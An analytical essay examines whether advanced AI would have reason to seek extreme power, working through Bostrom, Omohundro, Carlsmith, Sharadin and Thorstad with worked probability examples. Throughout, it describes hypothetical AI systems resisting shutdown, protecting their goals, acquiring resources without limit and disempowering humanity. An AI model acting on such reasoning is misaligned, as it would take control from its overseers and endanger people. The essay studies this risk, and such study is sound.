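# Is seeking power useful enough that advanced AI would have reason to do it?

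## The argument from power-seeking and the objection to it

The argument from power-seeking is one of the main reasons researchers give for thinking that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computers, energy, factories and influence over other people all give an agent some power. Since these things help with almost any project, a capable AI system would have a reason to acquire them whatever it was trying to do. If the system were also misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from the ones its designers or users intended, this could bring it into conflict with the people who hold most of those things now. The fear is that this could end in the disempowerment of humanity, which is the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Disempowerment is usually called takeover when AI systems bring it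 about on purpose.

Hardly anyone disputes that some power is useful, but people disagree about how much. A delivery robot needs a charged battery and a clear pavement, but it is far from obvious that running the national grid would help it deliver a parcel. The argument supports a conclusion of catastrophe only if extreme accumulation (acquiring so much power that humanity loses control of its future) serves most goals better than moderate accumulation, which leaves people safe and in charge. The advantage must also be large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of acquiring that much power.

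### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent, loosely, is anything that pursues objectives using a model of the world. A person is an agent, and a sufficiently sophisticated computer program could be one too, whether or not it feels anything. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. If someone saves up for a flight to New York to see her sister, buying the ticket is an instrumental goal and seeing her sister is probably a final one.

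Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals vary independently, like two axes at right angles. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve one aim as well as another. He allows a few minor exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

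The thesis holds even if some goals are irrational in a richer sense. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Perhaps that is unreasonable, but he could still be a superb planner, and an agent's influence over the world comes from its planning.

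The orthogonality thesis concerns only which agents are possible, so nothing follows from it about which ones people will build. Bostrom also claims that a superintelligence (a system whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) would probably be easier to build with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than with human-like values. That is an empirical guess from 2012, and the thesis does not depend on it.

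### Why some means help with almost any goal

Even if a superintelligence could want practically anything, its behavior may be partly predictable, because agents with very different final goals may still need the same things to achieve them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made an early case for this with a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, goes through the example.

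If someone switches the chess robot off, it plays no more games. That is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it has a reason to prevent it. Faster algorithms would improve every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite its own software. But a careless rewrite that changed its goal would spoil those games, so it also has a reason to protect the goal. Matter, space, time and free energy would all help it pursue chess more effectively, and its goal gives it no reason to care who has them now. The robot has all these reasons even though nobody gave it a fear of death or a desire for property. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that his nine-year-old nephew understood the point about the off switch and explained it to his friends, while some adults in his lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to object.

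The example relies on expected utility theory, from economics. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to move toward this pattern because departures from it waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive around that circuit forever, burning fuel without ending up better off. A system that can inspect its own design would look for such waste and eliminate it, at least where the repair is easy. Bostrom is less insistent, remarking that an agent may lose little by keeping a few incoherent beliefs if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

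Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, so careful designers might overcome them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge that takes willpower to resist. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing helps most people in modern societies stay out of trouble and get on with what they care about.

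Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis, and most of the later literature starts from it. He argues that several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five. The first is survival, because an agent that still exists next year can keep working for its goal. The second is keeping its present goal, because a later self with a different goal would work for that instead. The other three are better reasoning, which improves its decisions; better technology, which lets it do more with the resources it has; and more resources, which give it more to work with.

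Bostrom qualifies each of these claims. An agent might gain by changing its goals if that were the only way to convince a partner that it would honor a deal. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Expansion may often not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to acquire resources or turn them into something useful, and the same may hold for an agent with competitors of similar strength. His claim about unlimited resource acquisition applies to a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals, which could send self-copying probes into space and harvest other solar systems using little more than the resources needed for the first successful launch.

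Bostrom illustrates where this leads with an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal digits of pi. There is no last digit, so the agent could always calculate more. Doing so takes computers, which require matter and energy. Humans are made of matter, use a lot of energy, and might try to switch the agent off. Bostrom concludes that in many situations such an agent would have reason to acquire physical resources without limit and to eliminate threats to itself if it could. It might cooperate with people at first, but it would stop once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate.

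Under that last condition, the agent turns against humanity only if destroying it would serve the agent's goals better than cooperating with it. Bostrom's example does not show how often that would be true, or for how many goals.

### Six premises, and where convergence enters

For a full argument from these ideas to catastrophe, many writers turn to a report by Joseph Carlsmith, written when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lays out six premises about the period up to 2070, each of them conditional on the ones before it:

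1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
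4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, that is, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 percent but called the figure highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

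The argument relies on instrumental convergence in its middle premises. The first two premises are about engineering and economics, and the sixth is about what would count as a disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, traces the dependence to premises 3 and 4. Defenders support premise 4 by pointing out that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and premise 3 by pointing out how hard it is to find useful goals for which power would *not* be valuable. The thesis also matters to premise 5, because a system that seeks a modest amount of power and then stops does not disempower anyone.

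Carlsmith illustrates what convergence adds with the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. This misaligned behavior may do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The danger would be much greater if the system hacked into outside computers to work out better ways of supplying that town, or resisted when engineers tried to take the grid back. Carlsmith hypothesizes that sufficiently advanced systems with the first kind of fault tend to have the second as well. He writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". One way to explain this is that power means having options, and the more options an agent has, the more likely they are to include one it prefers.

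Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. A grid controller might have the same faulty objective but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. He suspects this combination would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking an option it was well placed to notice. But he also lists this part of the argument among those where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

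An obvious objection is that people are intelligent planners, yet most show no interest in ruling anybody. Carlsmith answers that circumstances explain much of this. Founding a billion-dollar company takes years of effort and usually fails, so it makes little sense for most people to try, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. On his account, whether an agent seeks power depends on how much effort and risk it takes to get, as well as on the agent's objectives and scruples.

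### From a useful salary to world domination

Bostrom states the thesis in a single sentence that goes from what would help an agent to what agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad separates this into two claims and adds a third that he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs.

He calls the first one Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that those agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would mean the permanent and existentially catastrophic disempowerment of humanity.

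Money shows that the first two claims can be true without anything like the third. It helps with raising children, collecting stamps or endowing a hospital, so Goal Realization is true of money. Goal Pursuit is true of it as well, since most people look for paid work, and Thorstad says he hopes to receive his own pay every month. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. Far fewer people rob banks than draw salaries, and almost nobody tries to gain total and permanent control over humanity. Part of the explanation is that they would fail, but Thorstad adds that most people find the prospect of world domination rather unappealing in itself.

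The example shows only that the claims are distinct. An employee has a conscience, colleagues about as capable as she is, and a legal system around her, while a powerful AI system might have none of these. Still, the third claim needs its own argument, which could fail in two ways. Agents might reject a means that would serve one of their goals, because they have other goals too. Thorstad puts most emphasis on this possibility. Or the extreme version of the means might not serve their goals better than a less extreme one.

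### The objection from usefulness

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung (2025) set out an objection concerning the second possibility in order to answer it. They themselves take AI takeover seriously. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, and assume that it could dominate humanity if it tried. An AGI that had done so could pursue whatever final goal it had without human interference, which seems to give it a good instrumental reason to dominate humanity. The objection, which they label "against usefulness", challenges this reason and has three parts.

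Part of the objection is about how much an agent has reason to accumulate. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, and that accumulating extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources does not in general promote an agent's goals. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

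Another part of the objection, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put it, is that specialization generally has benefits, for AI systems as for others. An AGI may therefore do more for its particular goal by acting in ways suited to that goal than by following an indirect, all-purpose strategy like gathering power. For example, a system that wanted to prove a theorem might get further by working on the proof.

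Disempowering humanity would also have expected downsides, even for an agent that could make good use of the power. If these outweighed the expected benefits, there would be no reason to expect the AGI to try.

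## What it means to promote a goal, and compared with what

An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it helps with one of the agent's goals. Someone caught in the rain has such a reason to open her umbrella if she wants to stay dry and the umbrella would help keep her dry. Philosophers call this relation between an action and a goal "promotion." In a paper published in *Philosophical Studies* in October 2024, Sharadin argues that all the accounts of promotion philosophers have developed so far undermine the case for dangerous instrumental convergence.

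The idea that some things are worth having whatever you want is much older than worries about AI. John Rawls's theory of justice relies on "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. Kant argued, on a common reading, that everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help one another, because anyone with limited abilities will sometimes need help. Sharadin points out that these arguments have pleasant conclusions, since they give people reasons to cooperate and be kind. Bostrom reasoned similarly but reached a frightening conclusion, because he didn't assume that agents would want the sorts of things people want.

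### Bostrom's argument in two premises

Sharadin reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever the agent's goals are, trying to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes those goals.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, the agent has an instrumental reason to try to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

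Sharadin grants that the reason in the conclusion would be dangerous for an AI system to have, since a system that took extreme amounts of resources might leave people without enough. He also accepts premise 1, as nearly everyone does. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the remaining question is whether premise 2 is true.

Premise 2 can seem obvious. Energy, for example, is useful for almost any project, and an agent with more electricity than it can use can sell the surplus and buy something it can use, so one more unit seems always worth having. Sharadin finds this intuitive, but he doesn't think anyone should accept such a serious conclusion on intuition alone. If the argument works, perhaps nobody should build these systems, or only governments should. So he asks for an exact account of promotion, to see whether premise 2 is true under it.

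### More likely than what?

The most natural account uses probability. An action promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it, and Bostrom seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of increasing "the chances of the agent's goal being realized". But an increase has to start from somewhere. If G is the goal and φ is the action, the account has this form:

φ promotes G if and only if pr(G | the agent does φ) > B

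The left side of the inequality is the probability that the agent achieves G, given that it does φ. B is the baseline, and philosophers have found it hard to say what the baseline should be. Sharadin considers three proposals, using an academic called Artie as an example.

Mark Schroeder proposed that the baseline is the probability of achieving the goal if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, and the hiring is rigged so that he will get the job if he does nothing more. Any attempt to follow up will ruin his chances. Doing nothing is obviously the way for Artie to promote his goal. But doing nothing can't raise his chance of getting the job above the baseline, because the baseline is his chance if he does nothing. So on this account, doing nothing doesn't promote his goal.

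Stephen Finlay proposed instead that the baseline is the probability that the goal will be achieved if the agent doesn't perform the action. Suppose Artie will get a job if he emails either the head of department or the dean, and will lose it if he emails the president of the college. If he doesn't email the head of department, he will email the dean. His chance of getting the job is then 100 percent whether or not he emails the head of department, so on this account emailing the head of department doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees that he gets the job.

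The remaining proposal, which comes from Eden Lin, compares the probability just after the action with the probability just before it. Suppose Artie got the job and now wants tenure. He is about to adopt one of three plans:

| Plan | Chance that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

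Before he chooses, his overall chance of tenure is the average of the chances in the last column, weighted by how likely he is to adopt each plan:

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

If Artie then decides to publish sporadically, his chance of tenure falls from 0.911 to 0.75, so on Lin's account publishing sporadically works against his goal. This seems wrong. Publishing sporadically isn't his best plan, but it does help, because his chance would be only 0.001 if he never published.

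But the baseline depends on what Artie was likely to do anyway. Suppose he were lazy, with an 88 percent chance of never publishing and a 2 percent chance of publishing regularly. His prior chance of tenure would be about 9.5 percent, and publishing sporadically would then promote his goal, even though his chance of tenure if he publishes sporadically is the same as before.

The tenure case is adapted from one about marathon training in Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (2019). The paper reports that Lin knows his account has results like this and accepts them, so the case does not quite refute the account. But such results are a serious drawback in a definition.

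### Promotion as a contrast

Sharadin and Dellsén get rid of the baseline altogether. They propose that an action never simply promotes a goal, and that it does so only in comparison with some other action the agent could take. If ψ is the other action, their first version of the account is:

Doing φ rather than ψ promotes G if and only if pr(G | the agent does φ) > pr(G | the agent does ψ)

Comparing each action with a specific alternative resolves all of Artie's problems. Doing nothing rather than following up promotes his goal of getting the job. Emailing the head of department also promotes it if the alternative is emailing the president, but makes no difference if the alternative is emailing the dean. Publishing sporadically promotes his goal of tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

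People do say that an action promotes a goal without saying what they are comparing it with. Sharadin and Dellsén treat this as shorthand, with the context supplying the comparison. For example, "Buying a ticket helps you win the lottery" normally means that it helps compared with not buying one.

If an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, then instrumental reasons are comparative too, and Sharadin thinks that forgetting this can make a harmless claim sound alarming. For example, unless Brett wants to die, he is more likely to achieve almost any goal if he eats people than if he eats poison. He therefore has an instrumental reason to eat people *rather than poison*, almost whatever his goals are. If someone left out the comparison and told you only that Brett has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people, you might decide to keep away from him. But his reason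 should worry you only if people and poison are likely to be his only options.

### Extreme rather than none, and extreme rather than moderate

Premise 2 of Bostrom's argument is therefore incomplete. It holds that trying to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal, but it doesn't specify the alternative this is compared with. For the argument to be frightening, some alternative must make both the premise true and the conclusion dangerous. Sharadin argues that each of the obvious candidates meets only one of these conditions.

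If the alternative is acquiring no resources at all, the premise is very plausible, because an agent with nothing can do very little. But then the agent only has a reason to take extreme levels of resources rather than none. That would make it dangerous only if it had to choose between those two options, which it rarely would. Sharadin adds that people could make sure no agent ever faces that choice by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. His point is that if superintelligent agents were as dangerous as Bostrom thinks, an allowance shouldn't be enough to make them safe. He isn't recommending a basic income as a safety measure.

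Suppose instead that the alternative is acquiring moderate levels of resources. If only moderate levels are compatible with human safety, an AI with reason to take extreme levels instead would be dangerous in many situations. But Sharadin argues that the premise is then false, because for many goals the extra resources don't help. They wouldn't help someone buy a stick of gum, and extreme wealth would get in the way of being middle-class.

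The remark about basic income counts against arguments that rely on a comparison with having nothing, but Bostrom's example doesn't rely on one. His pi-calculating agent compares destroying humanity with cooperating, so an allowance would make a difference only if it made cooperating the better option for the agent.

Sharadin is right that the general usefulness of resources doesn't settle whether extreme levels are better than moderate ones. A defender of premise 2 has to show that extreme levels would be better for almost all goals, not just that agents need *some* resources.

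### Promotion as a closer fit

An agent can sometimes make progress toward a goal without becoming any more likely to achieve it. Sharadin and Dellsén give the example of an extreme ascetic who desires that none of her desires be satisfied. Her probability of success is always zero, because getting what she wants would satisfy one of her desires. Sharadin and Dellsén think she would still have a reason to take a pill that frustrated a large share of her other desires, because it would bring her closer to what she wants.

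For this reason, some philosophers think of promotion in terms of fit. On the simplest such account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the agent wants. Sharadin uses the example of Sia, who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach. A world in which she has counted 99 percent of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half, so counting each grain promotes her goal.

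Sharadin argues that this account doesn't support premise 2 either. If Sia comes to own vast resources, the world doesn't look more like one in which somebody has counted the sand. Similarly, someone with a million dollars who wants a stick of gum gets no closer to having gum by acquiring another dollar. On this account, extreme resources promote a goal only if the goal involves having them. A defender could reply that resources would make Sia more likely to finish her count. Sharadin answers that this reply relies on probability again, so it faces the same baseline problem and the same need for a contrast.

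But fit on its own is a poor account of instrumental reasons. Suppose you want 100 dollars and can spend one dollar on a lottery ticket with a prize of 100. You'll probably lose, and then you will be a dollar further from your goal. So if only the likeliest result counts, buying the ticket works against it, however good the odds are for the price. Sharadin and Dellsén therefore combine fit with probability in what they call expected fit:

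EF(φ) = the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of pr(o | the agent does φ) × F(o)

F(o) measures how well an outcome o fits the goal, from 0 if it completely frustrates the goal to 1 if it completely satisfies it. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes the goal if EF(φ), the expected value of F given φ, is greater than EF(ψ). The difference between the two is how much it promotes the goal.

For example, suppose Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. Someone offers to swap her 49 bars for a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning 100. The swap raises her chance of getting 100 bars from zero to 1 percent, so it promotes her goal on the purely probabilistic account, which seems crazy. On the new account, having 100 bars has a fit of 1 and having none has a fit of 0, so the ticket's expected fit is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. The swap therefore promotes her goal only if having 49 bars has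 a fit below 0.01.

Sharadin writes that his criticisms of Bostrom apply equally well to this combined account. That is true for the stick of gum, but the combined account is more favorable to Bostrom's own example, the goal of calculating every digit of pi. No amount of computing power would finish the job, so the probability of success is zero with either moderate or extreme resources. On the purely probabilistic account, nothing promotes this goal, and the agent has no reason to calculate even one digit. On the combined account, calculating more digits is presumably a closer fit, and extreme resources promote the goal if the agent can expect more digits by pursuing them. So the account that Sharadin and Dellsén prefer, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, allows for goals that more resources would always promote, though it leaves open how many such goals there are.

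### Does the contrast change what a rational agent would do?

A rational agent compares all its options, not just two of them, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Sharadin and Dellsén modeled expected fit on expected utility, replacing utility with fit. If an agent has a single goal and values each outcome by how well it fits that goal, an option's expected fit is the same as its expected utility. For that agent, the option that promotes the goal compared with each alternative in turn is the one with the highest expected utility.

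Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2 percent chance of achieving its goal if it acquires no resources, a 90 percent chance if it tries for a moderate amount, and an 85 percent chance if it tries for an extreme amount (lower because people might catch and stop it). Compared with acquiring nothing, trying for an extreme amount promotes the goal by 83 percentage points. This is a strong reason to try for an extreme amount, but it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent tries for the moderate amount because 90 is more than 85. If trying for an extreme amount gave it a 95 percent chance, it would do that instead, and the comparison with acquiring nothing would still be irrelevant.

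So the contrastive account adds nothing to the ordinary question of which option has the highest expected utility. This also means that defenders of instrumental convergence can do without the word "promote". For example, the entry *instrumental convergence* on GreaterWrong, a website that mirrors the rationalist forum LessWrong, defines a strategy as convergent if, for most goals that can be described compactly, the best policies are likely to involve it. The best policy is better than all the alternatives, so nobody has to choose a baseline, and Artie's troubles with Princeton are no objection to this definition.

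Premise 2 would then become the claim that, for almost any goal, the plan with the highest expected utility includes acquiring extreme levels of resources. The stick of gum and the middle-class life still count against this claim if there are enough goals like them. But that objection depends on the examples, and would hold even if the theory of promotion were wrong.

I would still give the contrast some credit (as would anyone who has nodded along to the example about energy).

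This contrast helps explain why premise 2 looks so obvious. When people hear that resources help with almost any goal, they tend to compare an agent that has resources with one that has none, and they rightly agree. The conclusion about extreme accumulation needs a different comparison, and it is easy to confuse the two. Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition" could mislead in the same way, because extra options may never hurt a rational agent but are worth nothing to one that already has the option it needs.

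Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply directly to Sharadin and make the right comparison. They argue that extreme resources would often be better than moderate ones, because they would give an AGI more ability to change its physical and social surroundings and process information. They also think that even slightly reducing the chance of someone destroying the AGI or changing its goals would be very useful for many goals. They offer these empirical claims as plausible rather than proven, and they don't dispute the contrastive account or defend any of the baselines.

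### How strong the reason would be

Their point about slight reductions exposes a weakness in Sharadin's formula, which counts any increase in probability as promotion, however small. His gum example therefore works only if the chance of getting the gum is *exactly* the same with one dollar as with a million. That may be true of gum from the corner store right now, since there is no time to make a million dollars first. It is less clear for a goal that takes ten years. An agent that has only moderate resources, and depends on people to leave it switched on, runs some risk of never finishing. Extreme resources would promote the goal, perhaps by a tiny amount, if they lowered that risk by more than the attempt to get them raised it.

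The strength of the reason then matters. In a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), Sharadin argues that even if dangerous convergent reasons exist, they are likely to be very weak, and possibly as weak as a reason can be. The *Philosophical Studies* paper mentions this conclusion in a footnote without giving the argument for it. The companion paper is not among the publications on his page at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

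Sharadin and Dellsén's measure of degree helps show when the conclusion would hold. If moderate resources already give an agent a 99.9 percent chance of achieving its goal, extreme resources can add at most 0.1 of a percentage point, so the reason to seek them must be weak when the goal is easy. But if moderate resources give it only a 10 percent chance, extreme resources could add up to 90 points, so the measure allows for a strong reason when the goal is hard.

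Even a weak reason can be enough for an agent to act on. The probabilities in the formula are conditional on the agent *trying* to get the resources, so they already include the chance that the attempt fails disastrously. If trying for extreme resources still comes out ahead by 0.1 of a point, an agent that cares only about its goal will try. Sharadin suggests that such an agent would also have strong instrumental reasons to acquire moderate resources. But by his own account, these reasons would favor moderate resources over none, not over extreme resources.

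Something else the agent cares about could outweigh a weak reason to seek power, as in Thorstad's example of the bank. He points out that slight misalignment is not enough to remove such restraints. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anybody. To accept disempowering humanity for the sake of its goals, a system would have to care far too little about disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the amounts it could realistically get would outweigh the harm. The less a system stands to gain from extreme resources, the less it has to care about people to leave them in charge. If Sharadin is right that these reasons are weak, even a mild concern for humanity might be enough to outweigh them for most goals. He would need a different argument for a system with no such concern.

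### Almost all goals, or the likely ones

Sharadin's argument is about what an agent has reason to do almost whatever its goals are, while Bostrom made the weaker claim that covers "a wide range of final goals". A driving license is useful in a wide range of jobs but makes no difference in many others. Similarly, if extreme resources would help achieve millions of goals but not millions of others, Bostrom's claim could be true while premise 2 is false. Sharadin acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom doesn't mean every goal, but the reconstruction still requires the claim to hold for nearly all of them.

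Some people do defend the stronger claim. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, describes many dangerous strategies as "useful for the vast majority of possible terminal goals" (a terminal goal is a final goal). This is much closer to premise 2. Sharadin's examples give some reason to doubt it, but they don't refute it on their own, since a few examples can't show what proportion of goals are like them.

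A narrower claim would be that the goals advanced AI systems are *likely* to have would benefit from extreme resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that picking goals at random from all the possible ones wouldn't produce this result. He also objects that the narrower claim gives up what made Bostrom's argument so striking, that it assumed nothing about what the agent wants.

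The objection about assumptions is a fair criticism of Bostrom's argument, but it matters less for the risk. Companies train AI systems for particular purposes rather than picking goals at random, and the resulting goals will depend on what they train for and how the training goes wrong. Even if someone could calculate the proportion of all possible goals that seeking power would promote, we would learn little from it about which goals AI systems will have. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the kind of reason Sharadin asks for when they argue that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Whether or not they are right, their argument is about likely goals, so examples like the stick of gum don't count against it.

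A serious risk also doesn't require most systems to have dangerous goals. Suppose that twenty advanced systems existed, and that each had a 5 percent chance of having a goal for which takeover was the best plan. If their goals were independent, the chance that at least one had such a goal would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real systems would probably share training methods, so their goals wouldn't be independent, and a system with such a goal could still be far from succeeding. But the calculation shows how the danger could remain even if a claim about almost all goals were false. Sharadin agrees that an agent with certain goals could be very dangerous. He denies only that anyone could know this about an agent without knowing something about its goals.

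## How much more a goal gains from extreme than from moderate resources

How much reason an agent has to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones depends on how its success rises with its resources. A million dollars is no better than one dollar for buying a stick of gum, but a million computers will calculate far more digits of pi than one. Sharadin distinguishes easy goals like buying the gum, humble goals like being middle-class, and open-ended goals like calculating digits of pi, and he complains that Bostrom largely ignores the easy and humble ones. Bostrom does use an example to argue that even a very limited goal could lead an agent to keep acquiring resources if the agent can never be completely sure that it has achieved the goal.

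### Three ways success can rise with resources

As an illustration with invented numbers, let x be the amount of resources an agent has, with x = 1 for moderate resources and x = 1,000,000 for extreme resources. Let u be how well the agent achieves its goal, where 0 means not at all.

| Goal | Formula | u with moderate resources | u with extreme resources | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | u = 1 once the agent has enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
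| Saturating | u = x/(x + 0.01) | 0.990 | almost 1 | about 0.01 |
| Linear | u = x/1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 | almost 1 |

The agent with the threshold goal already has enough, so it gains nothing from more. The agent with the saturating goal would be halfway to complete success with x = 0.01, and moderate resources, which are a hundred times that amount, take it 99 percent of the way. The agent with the linear goal gets the same benefit from every extra unit, and with moderate resources it has only a millionth of what it could have.

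These figures leave out the risks of trying to get the resources, but we can use them to work out how much risk would be worth taking. If an agent would lose everything by failing, the saturating agent should try only if its chance of success is above 99 percent, while the linear agent should try if its chance is above one in a million.

How much an agent gains from extra resources depends on what they can buy and how much the agent values having more of it. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill give the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. If every unit of resources makes one more paperclip, and the AI cares as much about the millionth paperclip as about the first, each unit adds the same amount of utility. Later units would add less if wire became more expensive as the AI bought more, or if the AI cared less about each additional paperclip.

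A goal can be open-ended without being linear. If an agent's utility rose with the logarithm of its resources, for example, the agent would always gain from having more, but going from a thousand units to a million would help it only as much as going from one unit to a thousand.

### Easy goals and goals that rule out wealth

Many tasks that people might give an AI system, such as translating a letter or finding a cheap flight, seem like Sharadin's stick of gum example. The system needs some resources to do them, but having more than that makes little or no difference.

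The goal of being middle-class is different, because extreme wealth would defeat it. On the scale above, u would be 1 with moderate resources and 0 with extreme ones, so the agent would have a reason to avoid getting rich. But the goal rules out only wealth, not other kinds of power. Someone who wants to stay middle-class for fifty years might still want the power to set tax rates, as long as it didn't make her rich.

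A goal of following people's instructions within certain limits would rule out takeover more directly. Thornley and MacAskill think that AI companies are aiming for something like this. For a system with such a goal, an egregious act of disobedience, such as seizing control from the people who instruct it, would itself be a catastrophe. This is reassuring only if training produces that goal. A misaligned system might end up with some other humble goal, but only by luck.

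### The argument from ever greater certainty

Bostrom argues in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that limited goals don't remove the reason to use more resources. He gives the example, quoted in Jason Crawford's 2023 essay on power-seeking AI, of an AI with the goal of making just 32 paperclips. Once the AI had made them, it could use some spare resources to check that they met the specifications, and then run more batches of tests. Each batch would be worth much less than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the AI would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

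The argument works because a rational agent is never completely certain of anything. The AI might have miscounted, or its camera might be faulty, so it can always make success a little more probable.

Crawford finds a similar example on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. It concerns an AI that only wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. Such an AI might build fortresses around the button and store energy for repairs. For any plan with a very high chance of success, there would be another with a slightly higher chance that used up one more star. (This goal is less modest than it sounds, since "as long as possible" has no limit in time.)

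Crawford replies that a button-pressing robot doesn't need to go from 99.999 percent reliability to 99.9999 percent, and that nobody has an economic incentive to build one that would use up a star to do so. He says people will instead pay for systems that understand return on investment.

The improvement is small, at nine chances in a million, but it is better than nothing for an agent that cares only about the button and has no other use for the star. Bostrom's argument already allows for steeply diminishing returns. The agent would hold back only if using the star had a downside it cared about.

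Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the paperclips have a 1 percent chance of being defective and that each test halves the remaining doubt. The nth test raises the probability of success by 0.01 × (1/2)ⁿ. Suppose the agent also counts each test as a loss equal to a one-in-a-million drop in that probability. The 13th test gains about 1.2 in a million and is worth running, but the 14th would gain only 0.6 in a million, so the agent stops after 13. Without that loss, it would keep testing forever.

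People stop checking because it is tedious and they have other things to do. Designers would have to give an AI an equivalent reason to stop, and that reason would have to cover the right things. An agent that minded only the tests it ran itself could build a second system to do the testing. Arbital raises a similar worry about AI systems designed not to optimize too hard. Crawford compares this worry to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who got a magical servant to fetch the water, and dismisses it as speculation on top of speculation. The worry is speculative, but handing a job to another program doesn't require much sophistication.

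Running more tests is also far less extreme than disempowering humanity. The AI would have a reason to disempower people only if they seriously threatened its goal and it could remove the threat without creating a bigger one. A war with humanity would probably endanger 32 paperclips in a drawer more than the people who occasionally open the drawer would. The argument is stronger for a goal like keeping a button pressed for a century, because people would have many opportunities to interfere.

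### Settling for good enough

A satisficing agent accepts any outcome that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. If it requires a 95 percent chance of making 32 paperclips, and an ordinary production run gives it 98 percent, it has no reason to prefer a plan that would give it 99.9999 percent. Satisficing in effect turns a saturating goal into a threshold goal.

However, a takeover that gave the agent a 99 percent chance of making its paperclips would also be good enough, so satisficing alone gives it no reason to avoid extreme power. The agent's choice would depend on the order in which it considered its options. If it started with simple plans, it would probably find the production run long before it thought of a takeover.

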